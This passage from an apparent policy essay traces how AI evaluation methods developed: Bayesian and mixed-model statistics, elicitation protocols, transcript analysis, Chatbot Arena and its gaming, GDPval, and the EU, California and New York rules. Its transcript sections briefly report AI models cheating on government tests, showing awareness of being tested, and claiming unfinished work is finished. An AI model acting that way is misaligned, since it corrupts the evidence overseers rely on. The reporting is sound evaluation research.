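Here $n$ is the number of attempts in a group, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single attempt (about 0.25 for a pass-or-fail task), and $\tau$ is how much the groups' true success rates typically differ. If a model passes 8 of 10 attempts in one group, averages 50% overall, and $\tau$ is 10 percentage points, then $w$ is 0.29 and the estimate is 59%. With 800 passes in 1,000 attempts, the estimate would be 79%, because more attempts give the group's own score more weight.

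This protects against overreacting to luck. But if a model really is exceptionally good at one dangerous task, the method will understate that result by pulling it towards the average until there are enough attempts to outweigh the pull. The strength of the pull depends on how the tester sets up the method.

Luettgau and colleagues connect their work directly to safety policies. They imagine a threshold of 25% correct and ask whether a developer should treat 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as risky. They want instead the probability that a model's true success rate is above the threshold. Suppose a model completes 4 of 20 tasks, and that every true success rate seemed equally likely before the test. Its score of 20% is below the threshold, but there is a 37% chance that its true rate is above it. With 6 successes, the chance would be 74%. A board deciding whether to add safeguards could use those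 figures, although it would still have to decide how large a chance to accept.

That makes HiBayES the clearest example in AISI's statistical work of a method with a governance purpose. However, the governance demand was less definite than the example suggests. Luettgau and colleagues cite Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, but Anthropic had replaced its preset tests with a written case seven months earlier.

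Luettgau and colleagues' evidence is also weaker than their argument. Two of their three demonstrations use large public benchmarks, where simple methods already work well. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly, and HiBayES gave a 95% interval of 83% to 85%. They say the ordinary standard errors were much narrower than their intervals, but a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. Calculated that way, the ordinary interval is 83.1% to 84.9%, practically the same as theirs. Only the third demonstration, with ten attempts per task, resembles the problem they set out to solve.

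The cost of agent tests led to another tool in 2026. Testers normally decide in advance how many times to repeat each task, but halving the margin of error takes four times as many attempts, so later attempts add little precision. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, which ends the repeats once an estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned attempts, though a tester who planned fewer would save less. In keeping with AISI's purpose, optstop requires more data before stopping if a model seems to succeed less than 1% of the time, because a single rare success may be what the tester is looking for.

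### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

NIST, which had run public tests of search engines and face recognition for decades, published its own statistical guidance for language models in February 2026. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things a single score can mean. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of that kind.

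Repeating a test helps much more with the first than with the second. Imagine 200 questions whose difficulty for the model is spread evenly, from those it never gets right to those it always does. The 95% margins would be roughly these:

| Attempts at each question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±5.7 points | ±6.9 points |
| 10 | ±1.8 points | ±4.4 points |
| 100 | ±0.6 points | ±4.0 points |

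Having the model answer the same 200 questions more times does not add questions to the test. A leaderboard can reasonably report accuracy on those 200 questions, but someone who wants to know whether a model could help with tasks outside the test needs an estimate of its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. NIST's *New Report* points out that two models can differ significantly on one measure and not on the other.

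Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a mixed model, which accounts separately for differences between questions and for an AI model's inconsistency on the same question. They tried it on 22 leading AI models and three benchmarks. The method gave narrower intervals than simple averaging but required more assumptions. It also estimated how hard each question was for the AI models. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, these estimates had little relation to the question writers' own difficulty ratings.

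Mixed models were already common in other fields, as NIST acknowledges. NIST lists buyers of AI among the people who might use its work but does not tie the work to any particular purchase or rule. It paid for the work as part of its general job of improving measurement, much as it had paid for TREC. Across all this statistical work, governments have adapted existing methods to the small, expensive tests that they and safety teams run. They have also given the methods official backing and may have hastened their use.

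### Drawing out a model's full ability

Even with precise statistics, a test can underestimate a model's abilities if the model does not perform at its best or lacks a tool that a real attacker would have. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, is a checklist for avoiding this problem. It includes choosing a baseline, running a pilot study, keeping practice tasks separate from the final test, and reporting the techniques that failed as well as those that worked. The institute had found that existing elicitation methods were inconsistent and transferred poorly from one model or task to another. The research AISI cites suggests that good elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

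METR (2024) had published a more detailed procedure 16 months earlier. It separates failures by how easily they can be fixed. "Spurious" failures, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions, have a simple fix that works everywhere. "Tradeoffs" are failures where a fix for one task might harm another, such as when an agent checks its work so carefully that it runs out of time. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. Testers first improve the agent on practice tasks. In the final test, they correct any remaining spurious failures or count those attempts as successes, and leave the real failures alone. METR said it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way and called its advice informed guesses.

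Most of the techniques, including step-by-step reasoning, tools and repeated attempts, came from people trying to make models more useful, but the treatment of refusals came from threat models. METR classes a model's ethical refusal as a spurious failure because someone who stole the model could remove the refusal with a little training, whereas a product team would see it as correct behaviour. AISI similarly starts from a threat model when it asks what attackers with different skills and budgets could get out of a model. People comparing commercial chatbots have little reason to ask these questions.

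METR's procedure was partly a response to commitments companies had made six months earlier. In a related document from the same day, METR warned that a developer whose model had crossed a threshold might come under intense pressure to replace the test with one that gave a better result. AISI contributed mainly by making its own teams work in the same way, and governments have since begun to do this together. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from early 2026, CAISI asked for comments on a draft guide. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, includes a part on elicitation experiments.

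### Reading what the agents did

A transcript, the full record of a model's messages, tool use and the results it saw, often shows why the model failed, which a pass rate does not. In October 2025 AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* described a study of 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which attempted 71 hacking tasks ten times. Many transcripts were longer than 10,000 words, so researchers read a sample of the failures, then used programs and another language model to search for the patterns they had noticed.

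One model's results were badly flawed because its pass rate counted refusals as inability. In about 30% of its attempts, the model sent hundreds of messages, nearly all saying that it could not comply. It typically entered these refusals with the tool for submitting flags, which it used about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Repeating each task ten times did not solve the problem, because the refusals were concentrated on particular tasks. AISI concluded that it could not tell whether the model could solve the tasks it had not really tried.

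Other models also gave up, some by declaring the task impossible or asking the user for help. One wrote a long farewell that began "My dearest friend". Two models hardly used their reasoning mode, although the testers had set it to high. AISI did not rerun the tests with these faults fixed, so the study cannot show how much the faults lowered the scores. The most detailed searches also covered only a small part of the transcripts.

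AISI then turned the method into software. Its *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* introduced a free tool in early 2026 that searches thousands of transcripts for refusals, broken tools and signs that a model knows it is being tested. The instructions tell users to check the tool's findings against human judgements before relying on them. Transect, released that October, helps testers follow an agent's work on a long task and check interpretations of that work against the record.

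Such tools can also find scores that are too high. CAISI built its own transcript search on Inspect and reported in December 2025 that it had found models cheating on its tests. In July 2026 AISI found cheating in all its cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI's 2024 repair of SWE-bench dealt mainly with scores that were too low, but an agency that intends to tell ministers what a model can do has good reason to look for both kinds of error.

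Other organisations also wanted to read transcripts. METR's 2024 procedure already told testers to review every final attempt that fell short of the best possible score, and companies that build products with AI agents had been recording their agents' actions. *Inspect Scout*, the documentation from Meridian Labs, which built the tool with AISI, lists several commercial logging systems whose records the tool can read, including LangSmith and W&B Weave. Developers use such systems to find out why an agent failed a customer, so the practice of reading transcripts would almost certainly have spread without AISI. The searches for refusals and for awareness of being tested are more specific to safety work.

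## Evaluations built for products and customers

Companies that sell or buy AI models need to know how well the models work, whether or not a law or policy requires testing. Since 2023, companies have funded some of the best-known tests in the field for this reason. If research and commerce would have improved AI evaluation without governance, these tests should be the clearest evidence.

### Votes between anonymous answers

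In April 2023 researchers at Berkeley, working with colleagues at Stanford and San Diego, opened Chatbot Arena, a free website where anyone can put a question to two anonymous language models. The user votes for one answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad, and the site reveals which models wrote them only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the researchers wanted fresh, open-ended questions because fixed ones leak into training data. They asked for comparisons because thousands of strangers would not apply a marking scheme consistently, but each can say which of two answers is better.

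The Bradley-Terry model turns these votes into ratings. It gives each AI model a single number, $R$, and assumes that the gap between two numbers determines how often one model beats the other. On the scale that chess players use, which Arena's scores follow, the formula is

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Suppose users prefer model A to model B in 75 votes out of 100. Those odds of 3 to 1 put A 191 points above B. If users prefer B to C in 60 votes out of 100, B is 70 points above C. A is then 261 points above C, and the formula predicts that users would prefer A to C in 82% of votes, even though no one has compared the two directly.

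If A and C meet and A wins only 70 of 100 votes, no set of ratings can match all three results. The program picks the ratings that make all the votes together most likely. Those ratings give A a 70% chance of beating B, B a 55% chance of beating C, and A a 75% chance of beating C. The leaderboard would not show that A is unusually weak against C.

The mathematics behind Arena's rankings predates AI companies and their regulators. According to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), Zermelo published it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Arena added votes from a crowd of users, and by January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people. Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to fact-check a sample of the answers and cast their own votes. The students agreed with the crowd between 73% and 83% of the time, and with one another between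 79% and 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the difference to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

Arena is strong evidence for the rival account. Karnofsky expected safety commitments to make evaluators guard against memorised answers, but Arena was guarding against them five months before Anthropic adopted the first such commitments. Arena also calculated confidence intervals for its ratings, which most academic benchmarks still did not do in 2025. Its sponsors were mostly technology companies and investors, including Google, whose models it ranked. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that their study of Arena "overlooks" safety.

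### From university project to company

Arena incorporated in April 2025, according to The Next Web (2026), and raised $100 million the following month. It launched its first paid product that September. *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*, which the company published under its earlier name, LMArena, describes two kinds of customer: AI developers who want to know how to improve their models, and businesses that want to know which model suits them. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Arena's annualised revenue had passed $100 million and investors valued it at $3.1 billion.

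Public and charitable funding for evaluation looks small by comparison. In the autumn of 2025, as Arena was starting to sell its services, Arcadia Impact was asking donors for $50,000 to maintain tests that government institutes relied on. Arena's investors had by then put in 2,000 times as much, though they were paying for a business and not only for better measurement.

The money also brought a conflict of interest. Pulse 2.0's *LMArena* names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use Arena's evaluations to refine their models, and Arena ranks all three. Arena argues that the industry needs a neutral third party. Voorhees said much the same about NIST's search tests, but NIST did not rely on income from the competitors it tested.

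### Competition for first place

A high place on the leaderboard became valuable well before Arena had anything to sell. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta privately tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4. No academic laboratory tested models privately in the months that Singh and colleagues tracked.

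A company gains from keeping only its best score even if all its versions are equally good, because every rating depends partly on luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the gap was due to chance, but a company that could discard the lower score would still move up four places. With margins of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

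Real versions also differ in quality, which makes the possible gain larger. Singh and colleagues simulated this, but they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, so its size is uncertain. (A 50-point lead corresponds to winning 57% of votes.) Picking the best version is reasonable if the company then releases it, but Arena did not guarantee that customers could use the version it ranked. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

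Every vote also gives a company a real user's question to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 openly available models together received less than a third. They also trained versions of a model on different amounts of this data. The version with 70% Arena data in its training mix had a win rate of 49.9% on a test of similar questions, compared with 23.5% for the version with none. The Arena data improved performance on other tasks only a little, which suggests that the model had mostly learned to produce answers that Arena's users prefer.

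Most of the lead researchers worked for Cohere, a company with models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of their own models was getting few votes. They disclose all of this. Their commercial interest doesn't affect the experiment with identical copies, and it was useful because it gave them a reason to audit the ranking when the winners had none. They believe their first complaints helped persuade Arena to publish its testing policy in December 2024.

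### Tests of paid work

Arena's users can judge an answer in a minute or two, but few of them could judge a legal brief or an engineering plan. OpenAI built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) to evaluate models on that kind of work. Its tasks come from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience and cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. A model produces the document or other work the task calls for, and professionals compare it with a human expert's version without knowing which is which. The method is similar to Arena's, except that the judges are qualified to assess the work.

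By October 2025 the best models were approaching the experts in quality. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that models did better with more reasoning effort, more context and better supporting software. This research on elicitation came from asking how much useful work a model could do. OpenAI released 220 of the tasks, along with an automated grader for people who cannot hire professionals.

All the listed researchers worked at OpenAI. One of them, Olivia Watkins, had told Latent Space the safety reasons for repairing SWE-bench, so the company's product tests and safety tests did not come from entirely separate people. Still, GDPval's stated purpose is to measure economic value, which OpenAI would have wanted to know even without a Preparedness Framework.

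*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has a more mixed origin. It came mainly from a safety nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, and the data supplier Scale AI, which had also worked together on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

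The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% at a high effort setting, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The twofold gap shows that the test could still separate leading models after 13 months of very fast progress. SWE-bench Verified had stopped separating them long before then.

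A safety nonprofit might build such an index to warn people how quickly AI could replace workers, while a data company might build it to show customers that it can assemble difficult tests. Both would want the same realistic projects and strict standard, so it is impossible to tell from the design whose motive mattered more. Anthropic then used the score when it launched a product. No safety rule required GDPval or the index, but commercial motives only partly explain why the index was built.

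### What product teams do with benchmarks

Those who expect governance to improve AI tests assume that people build better tests when they have a decision to make. Commercial need might improve tests in the same way, because product teams have to choose a model and decide whether it is good enough to launch.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided against using them. The academics mostly accepted a better score as progress, but people in product and policy jobs did not think a better score was enough for an important decision. One software developer said they had never seen anyone launch a product, or cancel a launch, because of a benchmark. Low scores had more influence than high ones. A sudden drop could send a team looking for a mistake or even end a project, while a good score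 only meant that testing continued.

Product and policy staff had nearly the same complaint. One policy researcher wanted to know a model's "absolute capabilities, rather than the relative capabilities". An engineer building tests for industry asked whether a firm should rely on several models that all score between 70% and 80% on legal work or wait for 95%, and whether it would matter if human lawyers scored only 60%. Such questions about thresholds arise even without a safety policy.

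Many of the interviewees were therefore building their own tests, using real users' tasks and advice from experts in the field. The same engineer's company kept its test data secret and made sure its model suppliers would not train on it. This is good practice, and better than what OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. But outsiders cannot check or reuse secret tests, and other companies have to start from scratch. Because such tests are kept private, commercial need may well have produced more good evaluation than is publicly known.

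However, buyers may test less than one would expect. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a leading American law firm whose lawyers had tried an AI assistant for more than a year, apparently without rigorous measures of whether it made them more productive. It also describes a law school that almost signed a contract forbidding any "test or review" of the AI system it was buying. The school had the clause removed at the last minute. These are only two cases, and the paper's account of the firm comes from a May 2024 press report. But both buyers could have afforded proper tests, and lawyers have more reason than most people to worry about errors.

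Ho and colleagues contrast this with American federal agencies, which the White House budget office requires to measure and monitor the AI they use. The contrast is old. According to a 1985 history of computer benchmarking cited by Hardy and colleagues, public agencies had to compare suppliers fairly and thoroughly, while private buyers could settle for cheaper, less rigorous comparisons.

### Work that depends on other people

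Even the realistic tests cover only some kinds of work. *Harder than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, November 2026) surveys 997 benchmarks and looks at what makes work hard inside an organisation. For example, after a merger, someone in a personnel department may need to find out when a group of employees officially started work. The calculation is trivial, but the facts may be spread across a handbook, a merger agreement and a former employee's memory, and some may conflict or be confidential.

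Barres and colleagues looked for six such conditions, including scattered information, limits on authority and colleagues with conflicting interests. They had an AI model read the paper behind each benchmark and support every finding with a quotation. The survey covered two overlapping groups:

| | Prominent benchmarks | Organisational or game-based benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 522 | 523 |
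| Mention at least one condition | 60% | 93% |
| Include at least one in the test | 23% | 77% |
| Measure at least one separately | 16% | 57% |

Researchers have evidently built plenty of tests with these six conditions, but those tests rarely become prominent. Prominent benchmarks are those that industry indexes track, that won recognition at leading conferences, or that at least two of five AI companies report. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index include none of the six conditions, because the AI works alone and has the relevant materials from the start.

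Coverage is improving, from only one of the 49 prominent benchmarks from before 2023 including any of the conditions to a third of those from 2026. The survey may also miss conditions that a test includes but its paper doesn't mention. Two of the survey's four authors work for Mercor, which earns over a billion dollars a year from AI training work and might gain if developers decided they needed more elaborate tests. Even so, the finding fits the incentives. A company that wants to compare models every few weeks needs tasks it can hand out and grade in bulk, and simulated colleagues who withhold information or change their minds make both harder.

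One finding in the survey favours safety research. In a firm, a purchase above a certain limit may need a manager's approval, or the person in charge may be out of reach. Barres and colleagues found only two prominent benchmarks with constraints similar to these, and one was a safety study, *Agentic Misalignment*, in which an executive's superiors cannot be contacted. Someone worried that an AI might exceed its authority has an obvious reason to include limits on authority in a test.

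### What customers did not pay for

Commercial demand brought realistic tasks, expert judges, very large samples and far more money than governments or donors provided, but it was much less likely to bring tests of rare, severe harms. Chiang and colleagues collected about 8,000 votes per model. If a model gave seriously dangerous help in one of every 10,000 conversations, there would be a 45% chance that 8,000 conversations included no example. A single example would hardly change the model's rating, and might even raise it, since a user who asks for dangerous help will probably vote for the model that provides it.

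Companies test for harms that their customers would notice. According to a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资*, Arena added an alignment ranking when it raised money in October 2026. The ranking covers three failures: doing things the user did not ask for, attributing statements to the wrong source, and claiming to have finished work that is unfinished. No law required Arena to measure these failures. Safety researchers worry about them, but they are also common and annoy paying customers. Most victims of a biological attack would not be the AI company's customers, so buyers had little reason to fund the biology trials.

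Commercial incentives also discourage companies from publishing bad results. Arena's private testing let companies hide them, and a company that keeps its tests secret can hide its failures too. There are exceptions, such as when OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro while rival models were ahead on it. Paying for a test can also give a company influence over it. Branford and Kraft describe how OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems commissioned by Epoch AI, and then advertised its o3 model's score on it. The two organisations had agreed to keep the funding quiet until the model's release, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Branford and Kraft think this undermined the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking. The arrangement doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, but outsiders had no way to tell whether it had. Without OpenAI's money, though,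 the test might have been smaller or come later.

Businesses set their own cut-offs for acceptable risk. A law firm can weigh the cost of checking an AI's work against the cost of a mistake, and it bears much of both. Nobody can set a limit on an AI's help with weapons this way, because the people at risk are not party to the sale. Private testing, however accurate, cannot establish how much of that risk is acceptable.

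Safety teams have nonetheless relied on tests that other people built for comparing models. OpenAI used SWE-bench, and METR used the index of ordinary benchmarks at Anthropic. Such tests were cheap, already existed and had scores for many earlier models, which METR needed to find a trend. But METR's estimate was too uncertain to show whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. A customer choosing between two models could ignore that uncertainty, since it would not change which one scored higher.

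## Binding rules in Europe, California and New York

Customers rarely pay for tests of harms that would fall on strangers, and a company can rewrite its safety policy when a test becomes inconvenient. A law can require tests that no customer wants, and developers cannot revise it. If high stakes improve evaluation methods, the effect should be clearer under legal duties than under voluntary promises. But the duties in Europe, California and New York are very new, and the earliest began in August 2025.

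### What the laws require

Only the European law directly requires developers to test their models. Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and carry out and document adversarial testing. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's powers to enforce it were due to start a year later, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide from the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. Those powers include demanding information and recalling models.

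The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies may follow the Code or show in some other way that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, is mainly about publishing a policy. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess capability thresholds. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments and the results. The law does not specify which tests to run or how good they must be.

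New York's RAISE Act is nearly the same since its amendment in March 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires developers to describe their methods "in detail", a phrase that California's law lacks. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out a larger difference: New York's financial regulator has broad power to write further rules. It could therefore set standards for testing later. (Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).)

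| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to test in a stated way | Yes, with details in a voluntary Code | No | No, though the regulator can add rules |
| Duty to publish and follow a policy | Signatories of the Code send theirs to the EU's AI Office | Yes | Yes |
| Duties begin | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Enforcement | Commission powers due from 2 August 2026 | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

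Both state legislatures wrote in their bills that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice. They turned company policies like Anthropic's into legal duties, mainly because some developers disclosed too little. The fines are also small compared with the cost of good evidence. California's maximum for one violation is about half the cost of the 2025 laboratory trial with novices.

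The state laws may discourage precise promises, since a developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law. A company that names a test and a passing score can violate its framework in more ways than a company that promises to use its judgement. SB 53 is unlikely to be the reason Anthropic loosened its policy. The new version was published eight weeks after the law took effect, but the rewrite had taken about a year.

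### Where the Code's standards came from

The Code is much more specific about testing. As reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, it requires test results to be accurate, reproducible and applicable to real settings. Testers must draw out at least as much of a model's ability as the relevant attackers could. They need enough computing power, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases.

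Most of this repeats earlier work. The Code's examples of good practice include measuring statistical power, which Card and colleagues had discussed in 2020 and Miller in 2024. METR's elicitation procedure of March 2024 already included checking for bugs and refusals that lower a score. Trials with novices and thresholds based on capabilities also predate the Code. The Code requires an "appropriate" safety margin but doesn't specify how large it should be, the question that led Anthropic to drop its sixfold buffer.

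The rules on access go further than most earlier practice. After releasing a model, a signatory must give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Biology researchers could get unfiltered versions of closed models only from the developers, so the access requirement could make new tests possible even though it introduces no new technique.

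One exemption from outside testing covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already accepted. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on short benchmarks, within a "negligible margin of error". This gives developers, who usually want high scores, an incentive to score low.

The exemption also requires more precision than many tests can provide. If two models each score about 80% and their results have a correlation of 0.5, Miller's paired method gives a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points on a 500-question test. The margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so if "negligible" means one point, the test needs about 6,100 questions. A strict regulator could create demand for larger tests or better statistics, but the Code does not define "negligible".

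### Laws and methods in order

Most of the main methods are older than the legal duties:

| Period | Legal step | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to January 2024 | US executive order on AI (October) | Capability thresholds; RAND's and OpenAI's biology trials |
| March to August 2024 | European Parliament passes the AI Act (March) | METR's elicitation procedure; Inspect; the repair of SWE-bench |
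| November 2024 to March 2025 | President Trump overturns the US order (January) | Miller's statistical guide; METR's time horizon |
| May to September 2025 | Code published (July); EU duties begin (August); California's governor signs SB 53 (September) | HiBayES; the laboratory trial; SWE-bench Pro |
| October 2025 to February 2026 | California's duties begin (January) | AISI's study of transcripts; NIST's mixed models |
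| March to November 2026 | New York amends the RAISE Act (March); EU enforcement powers due (August) | METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic |

The laws could have caused the earlier methods only if the people who built those methods expected legislation. There is good evidence that companies and evaluators prepared for the laws, but most of it concerns documents rather than methods. For example, METR (2025) released a template for company safety frameworks in August 2025, and an earlier version followed the third draft of the European Code. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists the policies of five leading developers, all dated between April and September 2025. Meta's is dated four days after the Code came out, and xAI's 18 days after the European duties began. Those dates suggest the companies had the law in mind, although Anthropic, at least,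 had been revising its policy regularly since 2024.

There is much less evidence that anticipation of regulation shaped the methods themselves. RAND's researchers wanted to inform regulation, but OpenAI stated other motives for repairing SWE-bench, as did Miller for writing the guide. California's law does fit the sequence Karnofsky predicted in 2024, in which lawmakers adopt what companies have found practical. But if he is right, any improvement in methods comes mostly while companies are acting voluntarily, and the law then spreads the results to developers that did not take part.

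None of the methods in the table first appeared because one of these laws required it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared developers' practices with the Code three months after the European duties began. It recorded techniques including flexible limits on how much text a model could use in hacking tests and five attempts at questions about weapons. Neither was new, and Anthropic had already criticised itself in 2024 for not scoring the best of several attempts.

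METR's contract to advise the European AI Office is a more direct effect of the law, because the office must judge companies' risk assessments and is paying for help. The work could lead to new methods for assessing loss of control. The contract also fits the advice of the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which describes safety benchmarks as still in development and wants policy to encourage people to build them. The Act therefore required state-of-the-art evaluation before some of the necessary tests existed.

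The laws may also have drawn attention to models that companies use only internally. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, normally every three months. In the same year, METR examined AI agents inside four companies. Its concern about such systems predates all of these laws, so it might well have done this anyway. The summaries sent to California are confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the requirement has improved the assessments.

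### The American reversal

The United States offers a test in the other direction, because it withdrew a source of governance demand. A month after President Trump overturned the 2023 order, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) wrote in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the government might close the US AI Safety Institute, and that a proposed rule requiring developers to report on their models and computing power might stall permanently.

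The government kept the institute, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and its technical work continued, including its search for models that cheat and its draft guide to benchmarks. NIST, its parent body, published its statistical guidance in the same period. Outside government, the time horizon metric and SWE-bench Pro both appeared after the order was revoked.

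So AI evaluation did not need the order to keep improving, but this is only weak evidence against governance demand in general. The order lasted less than 15 months, and the reporting rule was still a proposal when it ended, so the reversal removed fewer duties in force than it might seem. Other demand was growing at the same time. American companies still had their own safety policies, were giving the British institute access to their models, and faced new duties in Europe and California. A better test would need all these sources of demand to disappear together.

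By 2026, the federal government was considering stronger AI rules of its own while trying to limit state rules. DWT reports that an executive order directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In June, two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and bar states from regulating model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would be audited twice a year. A Senate draft in September went further and would have let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block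 unsafe models* (2026).

Regular audits or a power to block releases would create much stronger demand for reliable results than a requirement to publish a policy. But a developer or evaluator deciding in 2026 whether to spend several years on a new method could not know which rules would survive. The wind-power inventors in Nemet's study faced similar uncertainty.

### Rules designed to produce evidence

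Casper and colleagues make the best case for legislating while tests are still poor. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, for example, while requiring nutrition facts on the package is process regulation. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing information.

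They propose 15 goals for such rules, including risk assessments by developers and outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the EU fully met nine of these goals and the United States met one, because it had a government institute. California's law has since added several at the state level.

Casper and colleagues start their account of incentives with lawsuits. A company that records a danger creates a document that an opposing lawyer can use, and they quote legal advice that warns companies about this. Without a duty to keep records, the safest course may be to write nothing down. If every developer must document its tests, and courts can compare one company's records with another's, careless testing becomes a liability. Their account, unlike Karnofsky's, relies on outsiders who can read the records and punish bad work.

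However, their argument is about getting more evidence of risk, which doesn't necessarily require better tests. They answer the objection that their rules would burden developers by noting that leading companies have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list. That makes the rules easier to accept, but it also suggests that the best-prepared companies could comply without improving anything.

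Incident reports could improve tests more directly by showing where the tests had failed. If a model passed its safety tests and then caused harm, its developer would have a reason to find out what the tests had missed. SB 53 requires developers to report critical incidents within 15 days. But the law's definition of these incidents mostly covers events involving death or injury, which should be very rare. The state will also publish only anonymised totals, which outside researchers could not match with a particular model's test scores.

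### Weak tests as compliance routines

Critics can object that early rules preserve whatever tests exist when legislators act. A company's lawyers will prefer a test that a regulator has already accepted to a better one that might raise questions. Casper and colleagues do not answer this objection. Deadlines had worked against better tests in two earlier cases, Anthropic's first policy and NIST's border mandate.

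The clearest sign of this in the European law is the Act's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations. The experts who led the drafting of the Code assumed that its safety chapter would apply to between five and 15 companies. But on the day the Code came out, they warned that the threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years, and they urged the Commission to update it or consider measures other than computing power.

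The drafters mostly avoided this problem in the rules on testing by describing the qualities of a good test instead of naming specific tests, which regulators may soon have to replace. They also required open-ended testing, which no fixed list of questions can satisfy. But the resulting standard is vague, and a company can meet a vague standard with a weak test. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a policy memo published nine months after the duties began, criticizes both the Act and the Code for not explaining what makes a practice state of the art.

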